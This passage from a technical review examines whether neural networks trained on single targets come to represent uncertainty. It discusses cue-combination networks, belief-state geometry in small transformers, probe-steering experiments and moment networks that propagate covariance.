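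Training the hidden layer seems to have helped. Orhan and Ma also tested networks with random hidden layers, in which they trained only the output weights. In cue combination, the RMSE of these networks was more than twice the optimal RMSE (a fractional RMSE of over 100%). They did substantially worse than fully trained networks of the same size in the other tasks too. An approximation theorem may explain why. With n adjustable hidden units, the approximation error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but with fixed units it shrinks only in proportion to 1/n^(2/d), where d is the number of dimensions of the problem. For d = 10, halving the error takes twice as many adjustable units but 32 times as many fixed ones.

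Training thus put the information into a form that a weighted sum could use. The random layers may still have contained the information, and a more flexible readout might have recovered it. Repeating the three-cue test with a frozen random layer in place of the trained one would settle this, but Orhan and Ma do not report that comparison. Such a layer might have done fairly well, since random networks often preserve much of their input.

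Experiments with other kinds of input give more support to the view that networks can extract reliability for themselves. When a reviewer asked why gain was an appropriate way to control reliability, Orhan and Ma pointed to two alternatives modelled on recordings from the visual system. In one, higher reliability made the population's activity more sharply peaked but left the expected total number of spikes unchanged. The trained networks still combined cues almost optimally, so they must have obtained reliability from the shape of the activity rather than the spike total. Orhan and Ma did not repeat the frozen-layer test with these inputs, so it is unclear how much of that information a layer would keep when its own task did not require it.

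The reviewer also noted that Orhan and Ma had not tried qualitatively different formats, such as separate neurons for the mean and the variance, which would be closer to moment networks, where both pass from layer to layer. They agreed and narrowed their claim. They also acknowledge that the tasks were simple, with answers that depend smoothly on a few combinations of the inputs. Even changing the number of distractors in visual search would have required complete retraining.

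A network can keep information about reliability without using it. The two-cue network's output changed with reliability in the right way, so this information must have influenced it. In the coordinate transformation task, the best output doesn't depend on reliability, and the test shows only that a new network could learn to use what the old one had kept. Testing whether a network uses the information would require changing its activity directly. In one experiment that Pohl and colleagues cite, researchers stimulated neurons that preferred a particular direction of motion, and monkeys' reports of what they had seen shifted towards that direction. Researchers could similarly make the frozen layer's activity sparser without altering the input. If sparser activity signals greater reliability to the larger network, that network should then give less weight to the third cue.

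### Gain versus uncertainty

Later criticism has focused more on what the result means than on whether it is correct. Lippl, Gerraty and colleagues (2024) cite Orhan and Ma in *Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer*, where they argue that near-optimal behaviour does not prove a probabilistic representation. They argue that any sufficiently flexible learner can reach near-optimal answers, so every sufficiently expressive neural network would count as probabilistic by that standard.

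They also share the concern of Walker and colleagues that uncertainty is easy to confuse with its source, such as low contrast. This concern applies to the sparsity code because Orhan and Ma deliberately varied only gain to change reliability in those networks, so a hidden layer that tracked gain would have looked much like one that tracked uncertainty. Lippl and colleagues propose testing for *source invariance*. An experimenter could make some images uncertain by lowering their contrast and others by adding noise, then train a decoder only on the low-contrast images. If the network represents uncertainty itself, the decoder should also work on the noisy images, whereas a decoder that had only learned to detect low contrast would fail on them.

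Their other test, *probabilistic transfer*, checks whether a system can apply its uncertainty correctly in a new task. Suppose a network learns to calculate the area of a square from precise measurements of its side, and then receives an imprecise one. The best estimate of the area now includes the variance of the side. A system that computes with probability distributions should make this adjustment without further training, but a rule learned only from precise measurements would not be expected to. Lippl and colleagues argue that cue combination cannot test this, because a system could get the same answers without using probabilities, by adding up a penalty for departing from each cue. The frozen-layer test does not show transfer without further training either, because the later weights could learn the new task from examples.

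This standard is stricter than necessary for testing whether training on point targets leaves information about uncertainty in the network. A later stage that learns from examples can use that information even if the original network never uses it as a probability. Source invariance matters more in practice, because a readout that has learned only one cause of error may miss the others.

The evidence from brains has the same problem. Walker and colleagues describe a study in which researchers estimated uncertainty from activity in monkeys' primary visual cortex, and the estimates helped explain the animals' choices in a categorization task. This held even among trials with the same image contrast. Lippl and colleagues object that the neurons may have signalled the monkey's own estimate of contrast, which can vary even when the true contrast is fixed.

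In a more direct comparison with an animal, Orhan and Ma had given a network the same sequence of categorization trials as one monkey, matched its input noise to the monkey's and tuned its learning rate to fit. The network reproduced the monkey's learning curve and the way its decision rule changed with practice. Networks trained in the same way learned more slowly than people, who had seen examples of the categories beforehand. The reviewer who found the theory incremental called the links to neuroscience "speculative at best". Complete data came from only one monkey, so the comparison shows at most that learning from errors alone could account for that animal's behaviour.

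## Sequence models trained on data with a known Bayesian solution

In Orhan and Ma's networks, the spike counts already showed how reliable each cue was. A single token in a sequence carries no such signal, so a network has to work out its uncertainty from the sequence so far. Researchers study this with artificial sequences generated by rules they wrote, which lets them compute the correct probabilities at every step with Bayes' rule and compare them with the network's hidden states.

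### Belief states

Consider a machine with two hidden states, A and B. At each step it prints 1 with probability 0.8 if it is in A and 0.2 if it is in B, and otherwise prints 0. It then switches state with probability 0.1. Such a process is a *hidden Markov model*. An observer who sees only the digits starts with a belief of 50% in each state. If the first digit is 1, Bayes' rule gives

P(A given 1) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

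The machine may then switch, so the probability that it is now in A is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The belief state is the pair (0.74, 0.26). A second 1 would raise the belief in A to 0.84, and a 0 would lower it to 0.43. As in the Kalman filter, each update needs only the previous belief and the new observation. This uncertainty is aleatoric under the earlier definition because even an observer who knows all the rules has it. More digits from the same sequence can still reduce it.

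The probability that the next digit is 1 is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.74 = 0.64. Anyone who knows this probability can calculate the belief from it, so finding the belief inside a network would show little more than that the network predicts well, which cross-entropy rewards directly. Only the information in a belief state beyond the next-token probabilities can be a by-product of training.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, describe a process that repeats a cycle of 0, 1 and a random digit. The observer doesn't know where in the cycle the sequence starts. After "01", the next digit must be the random one. After "10", it is either the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, with equal probability. In both cases, 0 and 1 are equally likely to come next. But if a 1 follows, the digit after "011" is certain to be 0, while the digit after "101"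 is random. By the general criterion, a good predictor therefore has to distinguish the two histories even though they give the same next-token probabilities.

### Belief geometry in small transformers

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the next token in sequences generated by two hidden Markov models. One, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. A belief over three states is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Each of the three tokens maps the whole triangle into a different part of itself, and repeating these maps produces copies within copies, so the possible beliefs form a fractal.

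For every possible input sequence, they recorded the 64 activations at the end of the *residual stream*, the running vector that each transformer layer reads and adds to. They fitted a linear regression from these activations to the correct belief. The fitted points reproduced the fractal in fine detail. The pattern emerged gradually during training. A regression fitted to 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle.

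In Mess3, however, the next-token probabilities determine the belief, as in the two-state machine. The other process, RRXOR, repeatedly generates two random bits, followed by a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It is a better test because many of an observer's 36 possible belief states give the same next-token prediction. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the network's representations of these states. Distances between the correct beliefs explained 95% of the variation in these measurements (R² = 0.95), while distances between next-token predictions explained only 31%. The network had therefore kept information about the more distant future, although it was trained only to predict the next token.

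The regression recovered the RRXOR beliefs only from the activations of all layers together, not from any single layer. Their absence from the last layer makes sense, since that layer only has to provide the next-token probabilities. A regression on all layers has more inputs, which makes a good fit easier. But in both processes the fit improved as the network's predictions improved, so training contributed to the fit.

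Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so a linear fit was not inevitable.

### How attention approximates the update

Belief updating is a chain of steps, each starting from the result of the last, whereas attention combines all earlier positions at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, examined how one-layer transformers trained on Mess3 handle this difference. They found that, for each earlier token, attention adds a separate push towards the corner of the triangle that the token favours. These pushes hardly depend on the other tokens and weaken exponentially with distance. In one version of Mess3, each further step back reduced the weight to 55% of its previous value.

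The two-state machine shows why this is only an approximation. A single 1 raises the belief in A by 0.24, from 0.5 to 0.74. A 1 from one step earlier contributes 0.19, and one from two steps earlier contributes 0.15. After three 1s, the sum puts the probability of A at 1.09, which is impossible, while the correct belief is 0.86. The sum overshoots because it treats each 1 as if it were the only evidence. In the trained transformers, the hidden states just after attention formed a different fractal from the correct one. The next component, a feed-forward network that processes each position separately, turned it into the correct belief geometry.

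Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, found an even simpler solution in a transformer with one layer and one attention head, which they trained on a single three-state process. It attended mostly to a few recent tokens, and the weights that map those tokens to the output almost matched the best linear predictor based on the last eight tokens. Such a network computes each prediction afresh from a short window instead of carrying a belief forward. Its hidden states can still correlate strongly with the correct belief, because the recent tokens largely determine that belief. A decoded belief state is therefore not evidence that the network performs the recursive update.

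### Steering the belief

Shai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether their networks use the beliefs. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, ran this test on the same Mess3 network. They used a probe to work out which change in the activations should correspond to a chosen change in belief, made that change, and compared the new output with the one that the new belief implies. They tried ordinary regression, *ridge regression*, which penalises large weights, and a search for the directions that steer the output best:

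| How they found the directions | Error in decoding the belief | Error in the output after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.0001 | 0.214 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Search for steering directions | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

Ordinary regression decoded the belief about 40 times more accurately than ridge regression, but steering with it had virtually no effect on the output. The reason lies in how regression sets its weights. Along each independent direction of variation in the activations,

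weight = covariance with the target / (variance of the activations + penalty)

Suppose one direction has a variance of 4 and a covariance with the target of 2, and another has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Without a penalty, the weights are 0.5 and 10, so the probe relies mostly on a direction in which the network barely varies. With a penalty of 0.1, they are 0.49 and 0.01. In the Mess3 network, a single direction with almost no variance accounted for 91.5% of the ordinary probe's squared weight. A tiny change along that direction shifted the probe's reading to a new belief but had no effect on the network's output.

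Testing the ordinary probe on held-out sequences would not have exposed the problem, because it still decoded beliefs about ten times more accurately than the ridge probe. The ridge probe's success is also limited evidence, because Emneby and colleagues changed the activations just before the readout, in a process where belief and next-token probabilities are equivalent. It shows that the final hidden state controls the predictions as expected, but not that earlier layers use one belief to compute the next.

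Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, studied processes in which beliefs contain more than next-token probabilities, using language models not trained on such data. They gave six open language models sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models, most of them newly designed. Each language model had to infer the process from the sequence. Linear probes decoded the beliefs with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. In two of the four families of processes, the probes decoded the beliefs more accurately than the exact next-token probabilities would have allowed.

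Balcells and colleagues then replaced the belief in a model's hidden states with one from a different history. The model's predictions moved towards those implied by the new belief, but inserting random beliefs had no such effect. They chose the change to the hidden states by fitting activations from beliefs rather than beliefs from activations, which avoids dividing by tiny variances. For most combinations of model and process, predictions made from the hidden states were also better than the model's own. Some of the decodability was generic, since even sequences with only short-range structure gave surprisingly high R² values for several processes.

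*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) shows that baselines are also needed with more realistic data. A model trained on text with eight hidden states represented a noisy version of the correct belief, but its R² was only about 0.08 higher than that of a control model that had seen the eight states equally often. The researchers attribute this difference to the first model having learned how one state constrains the next.

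### Learning the process as well as its state

In most of these experiments, the rules stayed fixed during training and only the hidden state was uncertain. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) changed the rules from one sequence to the next. They trained LSTMs, recurrent networks that carry a memory vector from step to step, on 14 families of tasks. In one family, each sequence of 20 observations came from a new coin with an unknown bias. The loss depended only on the probability the network gave to each observed outcome.

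For a coin, the optimal predictor needs only the numbers of heads and tails so far. These counts are a *sufficient statistic*, a summary that loses nothing relevant to prediction. They also distinguish a new coin from one already known to be fair. Mikulik and colleagues trained a small network to translate the LSTM's memory into the optimal predictor's statistic, and computed predictions from the translated state. Both the translated states and the predictions closely matched those of the optimal predictor.

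Translation in the opposite direction often gave worse predictions, probably because the counts don't determine the LSTM's state. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, for example, produce the same counts but can leave the LSTM in different states. The state contained information that wasn't needed for prediction, and the loss didn't penalize keeping it.

The match between states is weak evidence on its own, because even untrained LSTMs had memories that translated well into the optimal statistics in tasks that involved choosing between two slot machines. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that a large random network gives almost every history its own state, from which a flexible translator can recover the counts. The trained networks also predicted and acted almost optimally, which is stronger evidence. However, Mikulik and colleagues did not alter the LSTM's memory, so they did not test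 which parts of it the network uses.

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) describes a similar match in transformers. On sequences from the training distribution, the transformers' hidden states resembled mixtures of vectors, with one vector per training task, and the mixture weights closely tracked each task's posterior probability.

### Probing for entropy

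Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, directly measured the uncertainty in a transformer's predictions. In one task, the transformer saw examples from a random code that matched 20 input symbols one-to-one with 20 outputs. After 12 pairs, eight outputs remain equally likely for a new input, so the correct prediction has an entropy of log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The entropy of the transformer's predictions differed from the correct value by 0.003 bits on average.

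Training with cross-entropy pushes the output toward the correct entropy, but it doesn't specify how the network should arrange its hidden activity. Earlier in training, the attention layers' outputs for low-entropy cases were bunched together, and predictions late in the sequence, when few options remained, were less accurate than they later became. By the end of training, the attention layers' outputs lay along a curve ordered by entropy. This correlation suggests a link between geometry and accuracy, but doesn't establish that one caused the other.

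In a second task, each sequence came from a new hidden Markov model. Mamba, a recurrent design in which the input controls what the memory keeps, had an average entropy error of 0.024 bits. The LSTM's error was 0.41 bits, no better than a plain feed-forward network's. Linear probes on the last layer explained 40% of the variation in entropy for Mamba and 0.4% for the LSTM. This task is a less clear example of training on single correct answers, because Agarwal and colleagues describe the supervised output as the probability of each hidden state.

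An R² of 0.40 is low for a network as accurate as Mamba, perhaps because the linear probe's target was entropy. In the two-state machine, beliefs of 0.2 and 0.8 in state A have the same entropy, and a belief of 0.5 has higher entropy. No linear function of the belief can reproduce this pattern, so a linear probe for entropy can fail even on a network that represents the belief perfectly.

### Training on the variance

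Liu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification*, gave a transformer a separate output for uncertainty. Each training sequence consisted of examples from a new linear function with its own noise level. For each new input, the network predicted a value ŷ and a standard deviation σ. The target was still a single number y, but the loss was

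log σ + (y − ŷ)² / (2σ²)

In the earlier squared-error example, one input had targets of 9 and 11, and another had targets of 0 and 20. The best ŷ is still 10 for both, but the best σ is 1 for the first input and 10 for the second.

The best σ² is the expected noise plus the epistemic uncertainty about the function, which shrinks as examples accumulate. Explicit training therefore lets us read the total variance without a probe, but not its two parts separately.

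On new sequences from the training distribution, both outputs came close to the Bayesian optimum. Liu and colleagues then tested the network on noise with a typical standard deviation of about 0.5, 2 and 4, compared with about 1 in training. A Bayesian predictor that started from the training distribution converged on the new noise level as examples accumulated. The transformers departed from this Bayesian predictor, especially when the shift was large. A network trained on 65,536 tasks departed less than one trained on 4,096.

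Liu and colleagues conclude that near-optimal performance on familiar tasks does not show that a network performs Bayesian inference. However, a Bayesian who considered only the 4,096 training tasks possible would also fail to recognise a noise level of 4, so the network might be Bayesian with too narrow a prior. Either way, σ can be wrong outside the training range even though the loss directly rewarded accurate values of σ.

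Without such a loss, a network may not need a posterior variance. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Can Implement Preconditioned Richardson Iteration for In-Context Gaussian Kernel Regression*, trained transformers on a regression problem whose posterior mean and variance both have exact formulas. The predictions got closer to the posterior mean from layer to layer. They propose that the transformers solve a system of equations by repeated correction, which gives the mean without computing the variance.

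### Decodable quantities that the output does not read

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, studied a similar question in arithmetic, where the candidate intermediate steps are explicit. Their transformers received a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and had to give the digit at position D of N written in base B. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the answer is 15. The textbook method is to compute Bᴰ, divide N by it, round down and take the remainder after dividing by B. The transformers answered 99.83% of new questions correctly.

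Linear probes suggested that the networks followed the textbook method. At the token for D, the probes decoded Bᴰ with an R² of 1.00 and the quotient N/Bᴰ with an R² of 0.96. Darade and Thorat then replaced what the output positions read from this token with the corresponding information from another prompt. If the output positions read the quotient there, using a prompt with a different N or B should have changed the answer, but it never did. When only D differed, the answer switched to that of the other prompt 99.84% of the time. The output positions were therefore reading the digit position from this token, not the quotient.

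Much of the decodability was also present before training, in some cases almost at its final level. Darade and Thorat tested only one route through the network and did not work out how the output positions combine what they receive, so the quotient might still play a part elsewhere. But the R² of 0.96 was misleading for the route that the probes had made most plausible.

The same could be true of a decoded variance or belief state. A direct test would use two histories that have the same next-token probabilities but different beliefs, such as "01" and "10" in the repeating process. Researchers could swap only the part of the hidden states from which a probe decodes the belief, and check whether the prediction for the digit after next changes. A transformer might still bypass the swapped belief by using the original tokens again. Balcells and colleagues came close to this test when they shifted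 beliefs in a direction that leaves the next-token probabilities unchanged. They could decode the effects in later layers, but it remains unresolved whether the extra information influences later predictions.

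## Networks that carry a mean and a covariance through every layer

In the networks described so far, information about uncertainty was mixed in with the rest of the hidden activity, so researchers needed probes or frozen layers to find it. A *moment network* represents it separately. Each layer passes on a mean for every unit and a covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each unit and the covariance of each pair of units. Ma, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic computation and uncertainty quantification with emerging covariance*, trained such networks with losses that compare only the output mean with the target. They report that the output covariance nevertheless came to indicate which predictions were wrong. (The first author, Hengyuan Ma, is not the Ma of Orhan and Ma.)

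### From one layer to the next

A moment network is a shortcut for simulating a noisy network. In the noisy version, random noise enters at every layer, so repeated runs on the same input give a spread of outputs. The moment network estimates the mean μ and covariance C of that spread in a single pass:

input: μ = x, C = σ²I  
weighted sum: μ̄ = Wμ + b, C̄ = WCWᵀ + σ²I  
activation: new μ and new C, computed from μ̄ and C̄  
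output: mean Wμ, covariance WCWᵀ

W stands for a layer's weights, b for its biases and I for the identity matrix. The experimenter chooses σ, the standard deviation of the injected noise, which was 0.2 in most of the experiments. The same weights act on the mean and the covariance. Doubling the weight on an input doubles that input's contribution to the mean of the sum and quadruples its contribution to the variance.

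For a ReLU whose input has mean a and standard deviation s, with z = a/s, the activation step is

output mean = a Φ(z) + s φ(z)  
output variance = (a² + s²) Φ(z) + a s φ(z) − (output mean)²

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) is its density. With an input variance of 1, the formulas give:

| Input mean | Output mean | Output variance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
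| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| −2 | 0.01 | 0.006 |

The unit is almost always active at an input mean of 3 and passes the noise on unchanged, while at −2 it is almost always off and blocks the noise. If training moves the input mean from −2 to 3 because that improves the prediction, the output variance rises more than a hundredfold, even though nothing in the loss rewards a higher variance.

Ma and colleagues also use Heaviside units, which output 1 if their input is at least zero and 0 otherwise. The output mean is p = Φ(z), the probability of a 1, and the variance is p(1 − p), so the mean of a single unit determines its variance.

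The formulas treat the input to every activation as normally distributed. *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* (2026) points out that this is an approximation for every hidden layer except the first. To compute the covariance between two units, Ma and colleagues also assume that the units are weakly correlated. When they simulated the noisy version of a trained network, its output mean and covariance agreed well with the moment network's.

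### Training only the mean

The covariance can affect the loss, because the mean of a ReLU's output depends on the variance of its input. With an input mean of 0.5, the output mean is 0.70 if the input variance is 1, but 0.50 if there is no noise. Standard training would therefore send gradients through the covariances as well as the means. The rule of Ma and colleagues treats the covariances computed in the forward pass as constants and sends gradients only through the means. The covariances still change during training, because they depend on the same weights as the means.

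This differs from training a noisy network on its average squared error, which equals

(output mean − target)² + output variance

The second term would push the variance towards zero. Ma and colleagues' loss leaves it out, so the loss does not directly push the variance up or down.

The network seems to make limited use of its covariance. When Ma and colleagues removed the noise from the first two stages of a trained Heaviside network, its accuracy on handwritten digits fell only from 97.97% to 97.45%.

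### Three theorems and their main assumption

Ma and colleagues support the rule with three theorems. All three assume that there is a correct network, with the same architecture as the trained one, whose noisy outputs follow the same distribution as the data. The first theorem states that, with a suitable schedule of learning rates, training reaches a point where the gradient is zero. The second states that, at this point, the trained network has the same means and variances as the correct one at every layer. The covariances between units may still be wrong, but the third theorem states that the output covariance approaches the correct one as the number of layers goes to infinity, provided that the errors shrink fast enough from layer to layer.

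Assuming that the network is correct is a strong assumption, because it means all the unpredictability in the data comes from noise passing through the same weights that produce the mean. Real outcomes can vary for other reasons, such as a faulty blood pressure cuff, and a network trained on the mean cannot learn variation that leaves the mean unchanged.

The proofs also start from Heaviside units, where a correct mean guarantees a correct variance. Ma and colleagues extend them to ReLUs by approximating each ReLU with many small steps. But the mean of a single ReLU's output does not determine its variance. An output with a mean of 0.70 may have a variance of 0.55, or almost none if the input is a nearly noiseless 0.70.

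Even when a correct network exists, a trained network can match its mean output without matching its variance. Suppose the correct network has two identical ReLUs, each with its own noise, and outputs the difference between them. Its mean output is zero for every input, but its variance rises from almost 0 when both units are off to 2σ² when both are on. A trained network whose output weights are all zero has the same mean and a gradient of zero, but no variance. The detailed proof avoids this problem because the network's outputs there are the Heaviside units themselves, so the data give each unit's mean directly instead of the weighted combination that a readout would produce.

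### Errors, depth and unfamiliar images

The experiments are therefore more informative than the theorems. Ma and colleagues trained a moment network with six layers of weights on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they used ten ordinary convolutional layers and tracked covariance only in the last three layers. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of a normal distribution with the network's output covariance:

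entropy = (n/2)(1 + log 2π) + ½ log det C

Here n is the number of outputs, and the determinant det C measures the volume of the spread. The formula does not include the output mean.

As training progressed, the entropy became higher for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones. The gap also grew from layer to layer. Ma and colleagues expressed it as a *separability*, the difference between the two groups' average entropies divided by the square root of the sum of their variances. During training, separability rose with test accuracy, with an R² of 0.68 on MNIST and 0.61 on CIFAR-10. The covariance therefore became more informative as the predictions improved, but two quantities that both change with training time can correlate without one depending on the other. (The appendix gives the same two values, to four decimal places, for Heaviside networks, so one pair is probably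 a copying error.)

Ma and colleagues then gave the MNIST network images of letters from another dataset, notMNIST. The covariance entropy separated correctly classified digits, misclassified digits and letters better than two standard measures based on the output mean: the highest class probability and the entropy of the class probabilities. Both standard measures indicated more uncertainty about misclassified digits than about letters. This is the study's best evidence that the covariance contains information the output mean lacks, although it comes from a single pair of datasets.

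### The regression results

For regression, Ma and colleagues trained small networks on squared error and compared them with other methods by log-likelihood. Log-likelihood is the average logarithm of the probability density that the predicted distribution gives to the true value. Higher is better, and a wrong mean or width lowers the score. The other methods included deep ensembles, which use several separately trained networks, and dropout, which switches off random units and measures how much the output varies.

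| Dataset | Moment network (ReLU) | Moment network (Heaviside) | Deep ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boston | −2.44 | −2.65 | −2.41 | −2.46 |
| concrete | −3.59 | −3.28 | −3.06 | −3.04 |
| kin8 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 1.20 | 0.95 |
| energy | −2.30 | −1.31 | −1.38 | −1.99 |
| power | −2.92 | −2.94 | −2.79 | −2.89 |
| protein | −0.97 | −0.92 | −2.83 | −2.80 |
| wine | −0.75 | −0.90 | −0.94 | −0.93 |
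| yacht | −0.29 | −0.40 | −1.18 | −1.55 |

Both moment networks did better than ensembles and dropout on wine and yacht, and worse than both on concrete, kin8 and power. Their large advantage on protein is probably an artefact of scale. Log-likelihood depends on the units of the target, and Ma and colleagues normalised their data to a standard deviation of 1. On normalised data, predicting a standard normal distribution for every input scores −1.42. All five comparison methods scored between −2.80 and −2.99 on protein, which would be much worse than this constant prediction if their data were normalised too, so their figures must be in the original units. If the original target had a standard deviation of about 6, normalising it would explain almost the whole gap.

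Ma and colleagues appear to have converted at least some of their results back to the original units, given the score of −3.59 on concrete. It is unclear whether they did so for wine and yacht, so the advantage on those datasets is uncertain.

They also tried three levels of input noise, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1, and kept the best result. The covariance in these networks came entirely from the input noise, so the noise level largely set the width of the predicted distributions. By selecting the level this way, the experimenters partly fitted the covariance to the errors, which training never did.

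### Sensitivity is not always uncertainty

To find out what the covariance measures, Ma and colleagues trained a network on points in a plane. Points whose two coordinates had the same sign belonged to one class and the rest belonged to the other, so the axes were the class boundaries. The entropy was higher for points closer to an axis, with a correlation of −0.85 between entropy and distance. The few misclassified points were also typically near an axis. The network amplifies the injected noise near a boundary, because a small disturbance there can change the answer, but the noise makes little difference far from a boundary.

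In regression, the same idea gives a simple approximation for small noise:

output variance ≈ slope² × injected variance

If the injected noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the output's standard deviation is 0.3 where the learned curve has a slope of 3, and 0.01 where the slope is 0.1. The formula does not include how far the training targets scattered around the curve.

Sensitivity equals predictive uncertainty if the network has learned the right function and its errors come from input noise of the same kind and size as the injected noise, as they might with a sensor whose error is known. In other cases the covariance may still rank predictions well by how likely they are to be wrong, because classifiers tend to make mistakes near their decision boundaries, but its size has no particular meaning.

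The ranking can also fail. If 70% of the labels throughout a broad region are "heads", the best output there is a constant 0.7. Because the output is flat, the injected noise hardly changes it and the covariance is small, even though 30% of the labels will differ from the best guess. Only the output probability shows this uncertainty. The opposite happened in the plane experiment, where points near an axis had high entropy although every label followed the rule.

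For a simple classifier with one output probability p, Ma and colleagues derive an approximate variance proportional to [p(1 − p)]². The squared term is 0.0625 at p = 0.5 and about 0.0001 at p = 0.99. The variance here is only another way of expressing p. A deeper network's covariance can contain more information, as the notMNIST result suggests.

These networks largely leave out epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models* (2026) splits the covariance of a network's output into a part due to uncertain inputs, a part due to uncertain parameters, and cross terms. Noise injected at the input covers only the first part. Ma and colleagues note that noise in later layers is equivalent to uncertainty about the biases, but the experimenter fixes the size of that noise. Two networks with the same weights and noise levels therefore have the same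 covariance, even if one was trained on ten examples and the other on 10,000.

Unfamiliar inputs may still get high entropy for another reason. Ma and colleagues suggest that training places the boundaries sensibly only where there are data and leaves them scattered elsewhere, so an unfamiliar image is more likely to fall near one. This isn't guaranteed, because in their formula for the simple classifier, the variance keeps falling as an input moves away from the boundary, even into regions with no training data.

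An ordinary network, trained without noise, would make a useful control. Researchers can calculate a covariance for such a network because, after training, the covariance depends only on the weights, the input and the chosen noise. *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (2024) lists the analysis of trained networks among the uses of such calculations, and *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) passes variances through the frozen layers of pretrained models. If an ordinary classifier's covariance ranked its errors equally well, the information would be a general by-product of learning to classify rather than a result of the mean-only rule. Ma and colleagues do not report this comparison.

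### Remembering an angle

Ma, Lu and Feng (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Working Memory via Moment Neural Networks*, later applied the idea to a task without class boundaries. They built a recurrent moment network of 200 units that had to remember an angle. They trained only the readout weights, which also fed the decoded angle back into the network, by fitting them to the units' mean activity for 20 angles. The loss did not include the covariance. In each test, the network received a noisy cue and then held the angle through a delay without input. They decoded the angle from the mean activity and the uncertainty about that angle from the covariance.

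Across 500 test angles, the network tended to make larger errors when its uncertainty was higher. Ma, Lu and Feng describe the correlation as comparable to the 0.6 to 0.7 that an earlier study found in people, who marked a remembered location with an arc and made it longer when they were less sure. The formula printed for the correlation is that of a covariance, which depends on the units of measurement, but this is presumably a slip, since the comparison with people would otherwise be meaningless. The relation weakened considerably when Ma, Lu and Feng set all correlations between the network's units to zero. A simulated spiking network with the same weights gave similar results.

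The amount of noise in the cue varied from test to test, but the covariance equations always used the same noise level. A poor cue could therefore affect the covariance only by changing the mean activity. This supports the claim that the link between mean and covariance can carry information about errors, at least in this network.

Ma, Lu and Feng also give a proof for a simplified model. They add the same normally distributed noise to the inputs of a learned function and a correct one. If the two mean outputs agree exactly for every possible input, the functions must be identical, and so must their output variances. The proof uses the fact that averaging over normal noise blurs a function the way heat spreads through a material. Two temperature patterns that are identical after spreading for the same time must have been identical at the start.

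This result requires the mean outputs to agree exactly. Suppose the correct function is zero everywhere, the learned function is sin(4x), and the input noise has a standard deviation of 1. Averaging over the noise shrinks the sine wave's amplitude to about 0.0003, so the mean outputs are almost the same. But the learned function's output variance is about 0.5, when it should be zero. Networks tend to learn smoother functions than this, but a low loss on the mean doesn't rule out such a function.

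A second theorem bounds the error in the variance when the loss is not zero. One term in the bound comes from noise added to the output, and this term remains even if the means match perfectly. For functions between −1 and 1 and output noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, it alone allows an error of 0.57, when the largest possible error is 1. Both theorems also assume that the noise levels are given and are the same in both systems, so neither shows that a network can learn how noisy its data are.

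### Variances with their own training signal

Gast and Roth (2018), in *Lightweight Probabilistic Deep Networks*, had already passed means and variances through image networks with the same ReLU formulas, which they credit to Frey and Hinton. Like Ma and colleagues, they chose the input noise level, but they trained their networks to give high probability to the observed targets. A variance that did not fit the errors therefore raised the loss, whatever the slope of the learned function. For a normal distribution, maximizing this probability is equivalent to minimizing the loss with the log σ term that Liu and colleagues used for their transformer.

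Deterministic variational inference, another method in Ma and colleagues' regression comparison, also trains the variance explicitly. It scored higher than the ReLU moment network on five of the seven datasets other than protein, though by only 0.03 on boston.

A separate training signal helps less if it concerns something other than the target. In *Gaussian Neural Networks*, Kuhn and Heusinger-Heß (2026) gave each hidden unit a variance and trained it to match how far the unit's activity differed from a learned typical value. To estimate uncertainty, they added noise with these variances to the hidden activity and measured the spread of the outputs. On four of five regression tasks, this method gave better likelihoods than a network trained to output a variance. On the fifth, estimating people's ages from photographs, it did far worse, with a loss of at least 7.57 against 4.50. It was also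 worse at detecting classification errors on handwritten digits (an AUROC of at most 0.954 against 0.974) and clothing (0.853 against 0.896), and about equal on three other datasets. Kuhn and Heusinger-Heß set the strength of the noise by hand and see no reason to expect good calibration by default.

### Random units trained on the task alone

*Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation* (Sarhangzadeh, Shebly and Oner, 2026) further supports the idea that uncertainty can be a by-product of ordinary training. Each unit in its networks switches at random between its usual activation function and an alternative, during both training and use. Training minimises only the ordinary task loss, and the variance across five runs on the same image is the measure of uncertainty.

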